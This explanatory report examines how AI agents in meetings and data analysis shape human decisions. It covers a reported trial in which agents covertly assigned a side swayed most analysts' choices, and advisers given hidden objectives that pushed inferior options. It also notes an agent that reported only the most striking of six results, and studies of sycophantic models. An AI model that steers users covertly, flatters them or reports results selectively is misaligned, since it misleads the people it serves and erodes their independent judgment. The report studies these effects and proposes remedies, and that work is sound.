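InsightToast's trial had 16 participants, mostly graduate students. Each held two 15-minute discussions with a researcher about which of two Canadian petitions to support, once with InsightToast and once with only a chatbot and search tools. With InsightToast, participants felt better informed (an average rating of 4.06 against 2.62) and cited more sources when they explained their decision in writing (2.31 against 1.25). The sources made their reasoning easier to check, but there is no sign that participants reasoned more fully, since they did not make significantly more arguments or give more factual evidence. The choice had no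 correct answer, so the trial couldn't measure the quality of the decisions. The researcher's scripted prompts also included factual questions of the kind InsightToast detects, which may have improved its results.

In the Jarvis study, 23 participants discussed research papers in 14 video meetings. A researcher led each meeting and inserted false statements from prepared cards. Jarvis prepared 164 contributions, of which 148 matched the paper under discussion, 15 were partly right and one was wrong. It acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors (62%) and 19 of the 32 errors that people made by accident (59%). The similar rates are the best evidence that it can handle real mistakes. However, participants knew to expect errors, so they were probably more alert than people in an ordinary meeting.

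### Models that listen and speak at the same time

Most voice systems work in turns. A simple component detects a pause, treats it as the end of the speaker's turn, and only then lets the main model respond. While the model is talking, it takes in nothing new. Such a system can't interrupt when someone says something wrong, because the main model, which understands the words, isn't triggered until the speaker pauses.

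The interaction model that Thinking Machines previewed in May 2026 alternates between 200-millisecond slices of input and output, with no pause detector. Goedecke explains in a blog post that the model therefore doesn't listen and speak at the same instant, and that its output is mostly silence while the user is talking. But because it can speak in any output slice, it can interrupt the user mid-sentence or react to something on camera when nobody has spoken. Searching and longer reasoning take more time than a slice allows, so a second model does them in the background and the first works the results into the conversation.

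In the company's tests, the model took 0.40 seconds to respond, compared with 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 at its minimal reasoning setting. It scored 43.4 on a spoken test of intelligence and instruction-following, behind the 48.5 for OpenAI's model with its longest reasoning. Very long sessions remain difficult because sound and video accumulate quickly, which could be a problem in a two-hour meeting.

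OpenAI has since released a model of this kind. *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) reported its launch in ChatGPT in July. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced access for developers in September, who can pair it with other models for harder reasoning. Thinking Machines has released general-purpose models instead. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) announced the most recent one in November.

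An agent that can interrupt still needs a way to judge when an interruption is worthwhile. Oh and colleagues point out that models which listen and speak at once are built to find an opening in a conversation with one person, and to treat every remark as addressed to them. Most remarks in a meeting are not addressed to the model. The two teams also disagree about whether the model alone should decide when to speak. Thinking Machines expects learned timing to outpace hand-built rules as models grow. Oh and colleagues surround their model with fixed rules so that no single output can make Jarvis speak. These rules have a clear advantage for an organisation that may have to explain an interruption afterwards, because a log can show which condition triggered it.

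### How these agents fail and what the record shows

A transcript alone doesn't adequately record what an agent did. For each contribution, a team also needs to know which remark prompted it, when the agent detected the remark and delivered the contribution, what source it used, and whether anyone opened the contribution. The record should also include contributions that the agent prepared and then dropped.

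Late contributions show up as a long gap between a remark and the agent's response to it, often with a change of topic in between. In one meeting, Jarvis explained a streaming protocol after the group had moved on to a survey. Repetition is also easy to find, and 21 of Jarvis's 164 contributions repeated a fact already given. In ten of these, a participant had supplied the fact while Jarvis was waiting to speak, and in the other eleven Jarvis was repeating itself.

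The agent's log doesn't record the contributions it missed. To find them, someone has to read the transcript for errors and unanswered questions and compare these with what the agent did. When Oh and colleagues did this, they found that neither Jarvis nor the participants had resolved 49 of the 223 problems. People who take the agent's silence as confirmation would accept any errors among these, which is the omission form of automation bias. Anyone introducing such an agent should tell its users that its silence doesn't confirm that what they said is correct.

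Distraction is harder to detect. InsightToast produced about one note every 30 seconds, and one participant said their "train of thought was hijacked". Possible signs include a high rate of notes, few of them opened, and sentences that break off just after a note appears. None of these is conclusive. For example, people may leave a note unopened because its title told them enough. In Schumann and colleagues' trial, people sent messages at the same rate with and without Scout, but a message count can't show whether anyone lost a thought.

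An agent's selection of facts can be one-sided even when every contribution is true, timely and well sourced. To check for this, a reviewer who doesn't know what the group decided can mark which option each contribution favours, then compare the tally with everything the search returned. If the search returned six facts on each side and the agent showed five from one side and one from the other, the agent's selection is the likely cause of the imbalance. If the search returned ten facts on one side and two on the other, the cause may be the queries or the document collection, or the evidence may really favour one side.

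### Why choosing facts already influences the decision

An agent can shift a group's judgment a long way just by selecting which facts to show. Suppose a group thinks options A and B are equally likely to be right, and there are eight independent facts relevant to the choice. Four favour A, and each doubles the odds for A. The other four favour B, and each halves those odds. Someone who knew all eight would still think the options equally likely. But if the agent shows three facts for A and one for B, the group will put the odds at four to one for A, a probability of 80%. The agent has said nothing false and offered no opinion, but the group is misled because it treats the facts it saw as a fair sample and can't see what the agent left out.

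Something similar can happen even when the search is unbiased, because these agents respond to what people say. If a group voices doubts about only one option, the agent will mostly look up facts about that option. In one of Schumann and colleagues' games, a group favoured Boston because it doubted San Francisco's pitching. Scout reported that the San Francisco pitcher had done well recently, and the group then favoured Boston only slightly. Scout had changed the group's forecast without giving an opinion. The change happened to improve the forecast, since the group finally predicted a Boston win by one or two runs and Boston won by two.

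Leaving people to find their own facts can also bias a discussion. One InsightToast participant said that, with only a chatbot, they would have asked questions that favoured the position they already held. Another changed sides after seeing evidence they hadn't expected. An agent can therefore make a discussion less one-sided, provided it offers information about options other than the one being discussed.

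One way for the agent to avoid favouring one option is to run each search for every option under discussion and let people open the results it didn't show. Always showing the same number of facts for each option would be a mistake, however, because if nine good facts out of ten favour one option, showing one from each side also misleads the group.

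## Keeping the decision with the person

An agent can move a group's judgment just by selecting facts, and many agents also argue for one of the options. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial of how often experts go along with an agent that argues for an option. The announcement, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions.

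### What the Anthropic trial found

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts data on a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. A rise in productivity of about 3 to 4% would justify extending it, but the board hadn't said how to measure productivity. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then made a recommendation.

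On the way they had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining, set against changes on other farms | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment |
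| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in every row. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

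On the four analytical decisions, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. This means about 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the alternative, so the effect of the agent's lean was 72 percentage points.

The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). This understates the agent's influence, because much of it came through the earlier choices. Each of those choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend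 or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent a side. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Yet they recalled most of their decisions accurately.

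It is easy to read too much into the 15%. People who have to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for the method and don't mention how they came across it, even if a colleague suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The figure still matters to reviewers of such work, because a well-argued justification is poor evidence that its author weighed the alternatives.

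Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called the result classic subconscious manipulation. That seems too strong, since the agent argued openly and its arguments were good. But it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

The analysts also may not have done anything wrong. Both options were defensible, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming, so accepting a sensible suggestion may have been a reasonable use of an hour. But their choices looked like independent expert judgment when they mostly reflected which side a coin flip had assigned to the agent. Without an assigned side, as in ordinary use, the agent still favoured certain options, picking the same five in 91% of runs. If many organisations consult the same model, their separate analyses may agree because of the model's bias towards certain options. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026)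 describes this as a risk of false consensus.

The agent seems to have helped in other ways. Eleven further recruits chose to work without AI, and six of their eleven analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with the agent. They also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. Because these eleven people chose their own group, other differences between the groups may explain some of this. Still, an organisation that removed the agent to protect its analysts' independence might well get worse analyses.

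The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers explicitly told the agent to take a side, which may have made it pushier than an ordinary assistant. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect participants, but with 50 people the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

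Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another 2026 experiment, on decisions that had a better and a worse answer. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it by a factor of roughly five to eight. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% of people called one of the two advisers with a hidden objective helpful, almost the same as the 87.2% for the neutral adviser. So asking staff whether an assistant helps is a poor way to find out whether it steers them.

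### Why people go along

Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it. In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. Many analysts probably had no view yet, so the agent supplied their starting point.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect, and it may make people less likely to admit it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices had as much influence on them as on undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

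Working with machines adds a specific problem, automation bias, which the classic experiments studied in flight simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simplified cockpit, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when instruments they had been told were completely reliable contradicted it. An earlier study by Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among professional pilots.

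Radiologists show a similar pattern. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used detection software. Six is a small group, but the result fits the idea that an aid can do the most harm to the people who are most skilled without it.

Time pressure makes all this worse because checking the work leaves less time to finish it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and they completed less of the test. A manager who counts finished work would rank these experts below people who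 checked less.

Disagreeing with the agent takes effort even when there is plenty of time. Accepting its proposal is easier because the proposal comes with a ready-made argument. To reject it, a person has to know what the alternative is, think of reasons for it, and perhaps defend the choice to a colleague who can read the agent's argument. In 39% of the decisions in the Anthropic trial, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

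People can't disagree with a choice they don't know about. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that analysed the link between immigration and support for the welfare state. The agent ran the same analysis on all six possible outcomes in the data and reported the one about unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its log recorded this, but someone who read only the result would mistake the most striking of six findings for the main one.

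The British innovation charity Nesta saw something similar when it repeated analyses with an agent. The agent used one kind of statistical model whenever it worked in the programming language R and reported a different kind of effect in Python, apparently because different software libraries are popular in each. In another analysis, its choices changed the headline figure by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data broke the method's assumptions, but the agent did not conclude this in any run.

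The Anthropic trial randomised only which side the agent took. It did not vary who spoke first, how much time people had or how hard it was to object, so it can't show how much each contributed. A remedy aimed at only one of them may therefore not fix the problem.

### Measuring good and bad disagreement

Before comparing remedies, an organisation needs to decide what counts as success. Less agreement with the AI is a bad target, because people can reach it by rejecting good advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that separate the two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

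relative AI reliance = correct advice adopted / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = wrong advice resisted / all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always took whichever answer was correct would score 1 on each.

Suppose a person judges 200 cases, sees the AI's advice on each, and then gives a final answer. For simplicity, assume that the person always keeps an answer the AI agrees with, and stays wrong when both are wrong.

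| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 130 | 130 |
| Only the person | 20 | 8 |
| Only the AI | 40 | 36 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 174 |

Alone, the person is right in 150 of 200 cases (75%) and the AI in 170 (85%). Together they are right in 87%, which counts as a success by the definition of complementarity because they do better than either does alone. Relative AI reliance is 36/40, or 0.9, but relative self-reliance is only 8/20, or 0.4, so the person gave up their answer in 60% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

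Final accuracy hides this, as a second person shows.

| Person | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers readily | 36 of 40 | 8 of 20 | 87% |
| Defers reluctantly | 24 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 87% |
| Always follows the AI | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 85% |
| Never follows the AI | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 75% |

The top two look identical in a report of results, and an employer would find out which one they had only when the AI got worse. If an update makes the AI fail on 20 of the cases that it and the person both used to get right, there will be 40 cases in which only the person is right. If neither person's habits change, the one who defers readily falls to 81% and the reluctant one stays at 87%.

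The measures can also be used to work out what is lost when a remedy makes people rely less on the AI. In this example, final accuracy is (130 + 40 × relative AI reliance + 20 × relative self-reliance) / 200. Cases where only the AI is right are twice as common as cases where only the person is right, so a one-point drop in relative AI reliance cancels a two-point rise in relative self-reliance. Suppose a new screen design raises correct resistance from 8 cases to 14. If people then adopt 33 pieces of correct advice instead of 36, accuracy rises to 88.5%. If they adopt only 30, accuracy returns to 87%, and everyone has spent more time to get the same result. They have still kept more of their own judgment, which might be worth the extra time, but the organisation should know it is making that trade-off.

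The cases that matter most are the rarest, so these measures give only rough estimates for them. If the count is 8 out of 20, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The measures also require the person's answer before the advice arrives, which most live systems never collect.

Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual idea of over-reliance assumes a correct answer, so tests based on it don't work for decisions like those in the Anthropic trial, where neither option was wrong. An organisation can use their method instead and randomly vary which defensible option the agent argues for. It then compares how often people choose an option when the agent argues for it and when the agent argues for the other. The gap ranges from zero, if the agent has no influence, to 100 percentage points, if it decides everything. Staff should agree to the test beforehand,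 but they needn't know which cases it will cover.

### Judging first and other kinds of cognitive forcing

The most direct way to counter anchoring is to make a judgment before seeing the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut the carbohydrates. In one design, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait for the AI's advice, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. For comparison, other participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation.

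Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. It mainly helped participants who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This is a problem for employers because the design may be least helpful to the people most likely to accept advice without thinking. People who dislike the design will also look for ways around it, such as typing any answer to make the advice appear.

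The experiment used a simple choice with a right answer and predates today's conversational agents, which argue back. The Anthropic trial gives some idea of the difference this makes. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The 60% figure probably rests on few decisions, because analysts can have spoken first in at most about 46 of the 200 analytical decisions, and the coin flip would have set the agent against them in only about half of those. Analysts also chose when to take a side, and usually did so only in conversation. A written answer with a reason attached might hold up better, but the trial didn't test one.

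The person is often right to switch to the agent's proposal, and should do so if the agent has a good argument they hadn't considered. If they made their own judgment first, they know they are changing their mind and have something to compare the proposal with.

Judging first requires time for a full unaided judgment in every case, including the easy ones where the AI would have saved effort. If recording an answer takes an extra 20 seconds, that adds a little over an hour across 200 cases. Some people will also stick to a wrong first answer because they have committed to it, which reduces accuracy. But judging first is the only remedy here that both gives the organisation the data it needs for the two reliance measures and gives its staff practice at judging cases.

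The person should record their answer somewhere the agent can't see. Language models tend to flatter their users, and an agent that knows the person's view may agree with it for that reason.

### Showing evidence for and against each option

Another approach is to stop the AI from recommending anything. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller criticises systems that give an answer and then defend it, which fairly describes the agent in the Anthropic trial. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the person names the possibilities they are considering, and the system shows the evidence for and against each one.

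*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working example for pictures of skin lesions. The user picks a diagnosis, and the software shows which features of the picture count for it and which count against it. It scores them by weight of evidence, which compares how likely a feature is if the diagnosis is right with how likely it is if the diagnosis is wrong:

weight of evidence = log₂ [ P(feature, if the diagnosis is right) / P(feature, if it is wrong) ]

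Weights are easy to read in base 2, where +1 doubles the odds and −1 halves them. In an invented example, a colour pattern that appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions has a ratio of 4, so its weight is +2. A smooth edge that appears in 20% of melanomas and 40% of other lesions has a weight of −1. If the two features are independent, a lesion with both has a total weight of +1, which doubles its odds of being a melanoma.

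The user still has to know the starting odds. If one lesion in 20 is a melanoma, evidence that doubles the odds raises the probability from 5% to about 9.5%. A person who sees a long green bar next to a short red one could easily think that melanoma is the likely diagnosis. Showing evidence without a recommendation leaves the user to combine it with the starting odds, which is good practice but a problem if they get it wrong.

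*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with a recommendation and with an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than people who saw a recommendation. Of the remedies here, only this one has a direct finding of better accuracy, but Miller helped test his own proposal and the work needs repeating with current models.

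*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives weak additional support. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, and people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The correlation between reliance and using explanations was small (r = .26), and the cause could run either way, since people who already distrust an AI have more reason to look at the evidence themselves.

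The main drawback of evaluative AI is the effort it takes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that it demands more thought and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The paper recommends the approach for decisions with serious consequences where the person has time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may remain the best choice for decisions at scale. An insurer with 50,000 small claims a month probably has no use for a balanced list of evidence on each.

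The method can also miss the right possibility, because the user may not name it and the system only assesses what the user proposes. One solution is to let the system add possibilities after the user has named some, so that the user still takes the first step.

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest a conversational version, in which the agent gives the best argument for each option or asks for the user's view first. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file can make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Such a file seems likely to change how the agent behaves, since a few hidden instructions were enough to make it argue for one side. But the trial doesn't show whether it would change what the analysts chose. They might still pick whichever option the agent put first or described more warmly.

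### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Many products add an explanation to the AI's recommendation and leave the rest to the user, but the evidence that this helps is poor. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in decision performance between people who got an AI's advice with explanations and people who got only the advice.

Explanations can help people accept correct AI advice but make them worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown similar examples as explanations adopted more correct advice than people shown a list of important features, but resisted less wrong advice than people shown no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, since the first effect could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9% and the second from 1.0% to 24.6%. An explanation is an argument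 for the AI's answer, so it makes sense that it would also persuade people when the answer is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Splitting the AI's advice into separate advice from each type of data measurably reduced how often people corrected wrong advice, although one might have expected visible disagreement between the parts to make them more suspicious.

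Showing the AI's uncertainty should in principle work better, because people can see when to rely on themselves. Suppose the AI in the worked example, which is right in 170 of 200 cases, shows 95% confidence in 150 of the 200 and 55% in the other 50, and that these numbers are accurate. A person who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case should follow the AI on the first 150 and ignore it on the rest. Together they would be right about 180 times, or 90%, and the person would spend effort on only a quarter of the cases.

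Both assumptions are doubtful. Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, and if the person is right only 55% of the time on those 50, the gain disappears. A confidence figure is useful only if the AI is right about as often as the figure implies, which an organisation has to check on its own cases. A wrong answer marked "95%" is presumably harder to challenge than one without a number. *Does More Advice Help?* says only that a simple confidence indicator "may help" people adjust their reliance. That is weak support for a feature that adds almost no time and appears in many products, and a reason to test the indicator before depending on it.

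A confidence figure has no clear meaning for a judgment call. It makes no sense to say that yield per hectare is 80% likely to be the right measure of productivity, because the right measure depends on what the board cares about. The agent should say that the board has to choose.

### Fitting the remedy to the work

Organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as proof that someone judged the matter independently. Herdagdelen and colleagues conclude that this proof is getting weaker, which KIberblick calls an uncomfortable conclusion for organisations. The researchers advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them. The abilities an organisation has chosen to keep at full standard are a sensible place to start.

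How to spend that time depends on the pace of the work. A doctor doing a colonoscopy can't write down an opinion about each stretch of bowel or read a list of evidence while the camera moves. The hospital could instead have the doctor search a stretch without the software, then switch on its marks for a second look, so the doctor still judges first. This makes the examination longer for a sedated patient, so it may suit only a sample of examinations.

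In a meeting, everyone can take a minute or two to write down the option they favour and one reason for it before the agent contributes anything beyond facts that people ask for. This helps protect their initial judgment from the influence of both the agent and the first colleague to speak. If the agent then changes several minds in the same direction, the group can see this and look at what the agent said.

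Analysis with a coding agent allows the most thorough check, because repeating the work takes little effort. Before starting the agent, the analyst can list the choices that could affect the answer and the option they prefer for each. Ten minutes of this would be a noticeable share of a 65-minute job. Afterwards, the analyst can read the agent's log for choices that weren't on the list, such as picking one outcome out of six.

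The agent can then run every combination. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses. If 15 of them put the farming service above the board's threshold, it hardly matters who chose the method. If only eight do, the recommendation depends on the choices, and the analyst should tell the board which choices matter and ask what it means by productivity.

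## What the assistant should do about a person's dependence

Asking people to judge first is one way to keep a decision with them, but much also depends on how the assistant responds to requests for help. It can answer outright, offer a hint, ask for the person's view first, or point out that the person has been relying on it a lot. A doctor who asks for a dose in an emergency needs the number at once, but a medical student who asks the same question while revising may learn more by working it out.

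### When to answer, hint, ask or comment

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer outright | The person needs the result but not the ability to produce it, or delay would do harm | The person gets no practice |
| Offer a hint | The person wants or has to keep the ability, and has time to try | The person gets stuck, or takes the question to another tool |
| Ask for the person's view first | The decision depends on the person's own judgment or values | The assistant may shift its answer towards that view |
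| Point out a pattern of reliance | The same request keeps coming up, for an ability the person wants or has to keep | The assistant may be wrong about the pattern |

Answering outright is the sensible default, especially in live work. Someone who asks about last year's budget during a meeting usually wants the figure rather than a hint. Hints suit people who know enough to use them. If the first hint fails, the assistant should give a fuller one, and if that fails too, the answer.

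An assistant that asks for the person's view may agree with it by default. Software can prevent this by having the model write its own assessment before it receives the person's view, then showing the person both side by side.

Pointing out a pattern is the hardest of the four to do well, because the assistant has a record only of the requests it receives. Suppose an analyst rates 40 contracts alone and asks for help with eight difficult ones. In the assistant's log, the analyst seems never to rate a contract without help. It is safer to give the count and offer a choice, as in "You've asked me to rate eight contracts this month. Would you like to rate the next one first?" Only the analyst should see this, because if managers can read such messages, people will probably take their questions to a tool that doesn't keep count.

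### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

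The constitution also lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among the model's aims. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Askell and Carlsmith consider it healthy to depend on a source, as people do on doctors and encyclopedias, without checking what they learn from it, if the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't. Staff who use an AI at work will often struggle to adjust their trust in this way, because they may not notice its errors.

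They also warn against overdoing the concern. Claude should avoid lecturing people, condescending to them about their ability to make decisions, and asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs.

Anthropic mostly relies on the model's judgment and gives it few fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. An employer can easily check whether an assistant gave a hint when a rule required one, but it is much harder to check whether the assistant correctly inferred what somebody would endorse on reflection. An employer that wants to protect particular abilities in its staff should probably write the rule into its own instructions to the assistant.

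OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, stressed intellectual freedom, meaning that AI should "empower people to explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on people's ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. That section does little to address the problem most employers have, which is that people can lose a professional skill without any emotional attachment.

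The first Model Spec, from May 2024, has a closer example, in which a developer has set up a maths tutor that gives hints, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI's preferred reply keeps guiding the student through the steps, so the developer's choice outranks the student's request.

Microsoft ranks instructions similarly in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published for comment on 14 September 2026. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code comes first, the deploying organisation's policies second, and users' preferences third. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models must stay within the bounds that organisation sets and must not expand their goals on their own.

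So an employer could require hints for certain tasks, and staff couldn't cancel the requirement just by asking. An assistant that began coaching people without being told to might be breaking the code. Neither Hennis nor Gibson reports a rule about users' dependence, so an organisation that wants one should plan to write it.

The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models. Hennis points out that this excludes other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so a buyer has to ask which model a particular feature uses. At publication, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and it planned a revised version for the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

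All three documents describe what a company intends. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Hennis reports that Microsoft likewise presents its code as a goal and does not guarantee how its models behave today.

### What models do in practice

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely models follow their developers' published guidance. The researchers broke the guidance into statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges included the developers' own models, so some models fell short even when judged by a model from the same developer.

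That audit covered behaviour in general. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to measure how well assistants support people's control over their own choices. It scores six tendencies:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

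Language models simulate the users' requests, and a language model scores the replies. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers and between the six tendencies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better.

An employer who wants staff to stay capable should therefore ignore the total and look at the scores for encouraging learning and leaving decisions to the user. These scores come from simulated requests, which can't show whether a real person becomes dependent over several months, and companies have since replaced the models that the researchers tested. An assistant could also score high on encouraging learning by teaching everyone, including people who only want a number.

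An organisation can use requests from its own work to test whether an assistant gives hints and direct answers when it should. It might write 25 requests that call for a hint and 25 that call for a direct answer, then count the mistakes in each group. An assistant that always gives a hint would make no mistakes in the first group and 25 in the second. A test made up only of requests from learners would miss this problem, because they should all get hints.

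In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, using automated classification designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for "disempowerment potential", a risk that the conversation would leave someone with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

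| Risk | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments that aren't the person's own | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that conflict with the person's values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. Rates were highest in personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral judgment on people it had heard about from only one side. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send word for word. Users usually took an active part, often asking what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and then accepting the reply with little resistance.

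These figures measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. They also come from one company's consumer service, so they are a poor guide to an assistant that checks invoices. The researchers found that the risk had grown over time but couldn't establish why. A change in who was using Claude, or in what they were willing to discuss with it, could produce the same trend.

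People gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which is a problem for anyone who judges an assistant by user satisfaction. Where there were signs that people had acted on Claude's judgments or messages, ratings fell below average, and some people expressed regret. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, so while regret can reveal a bad decision, it won't reveal a false belief that the person still holds.

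### Does flattery make people worse off?

An assistant that tells people what they want to hear can make them dependent in a particular way, because they stop getting the disagreement that would make them reconsider. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 models with people. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. (The 50% is relative. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, models would approve of about 60.)

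In experiments, participants used either a flattering or a non-flattering AI to think through personal conflicts. Those who used the flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has a reason to make those models more flattering.

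Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a more reassuring result in an experiment with 1,500 participants. A flattering model still made people more accurate on questions with objective answers.

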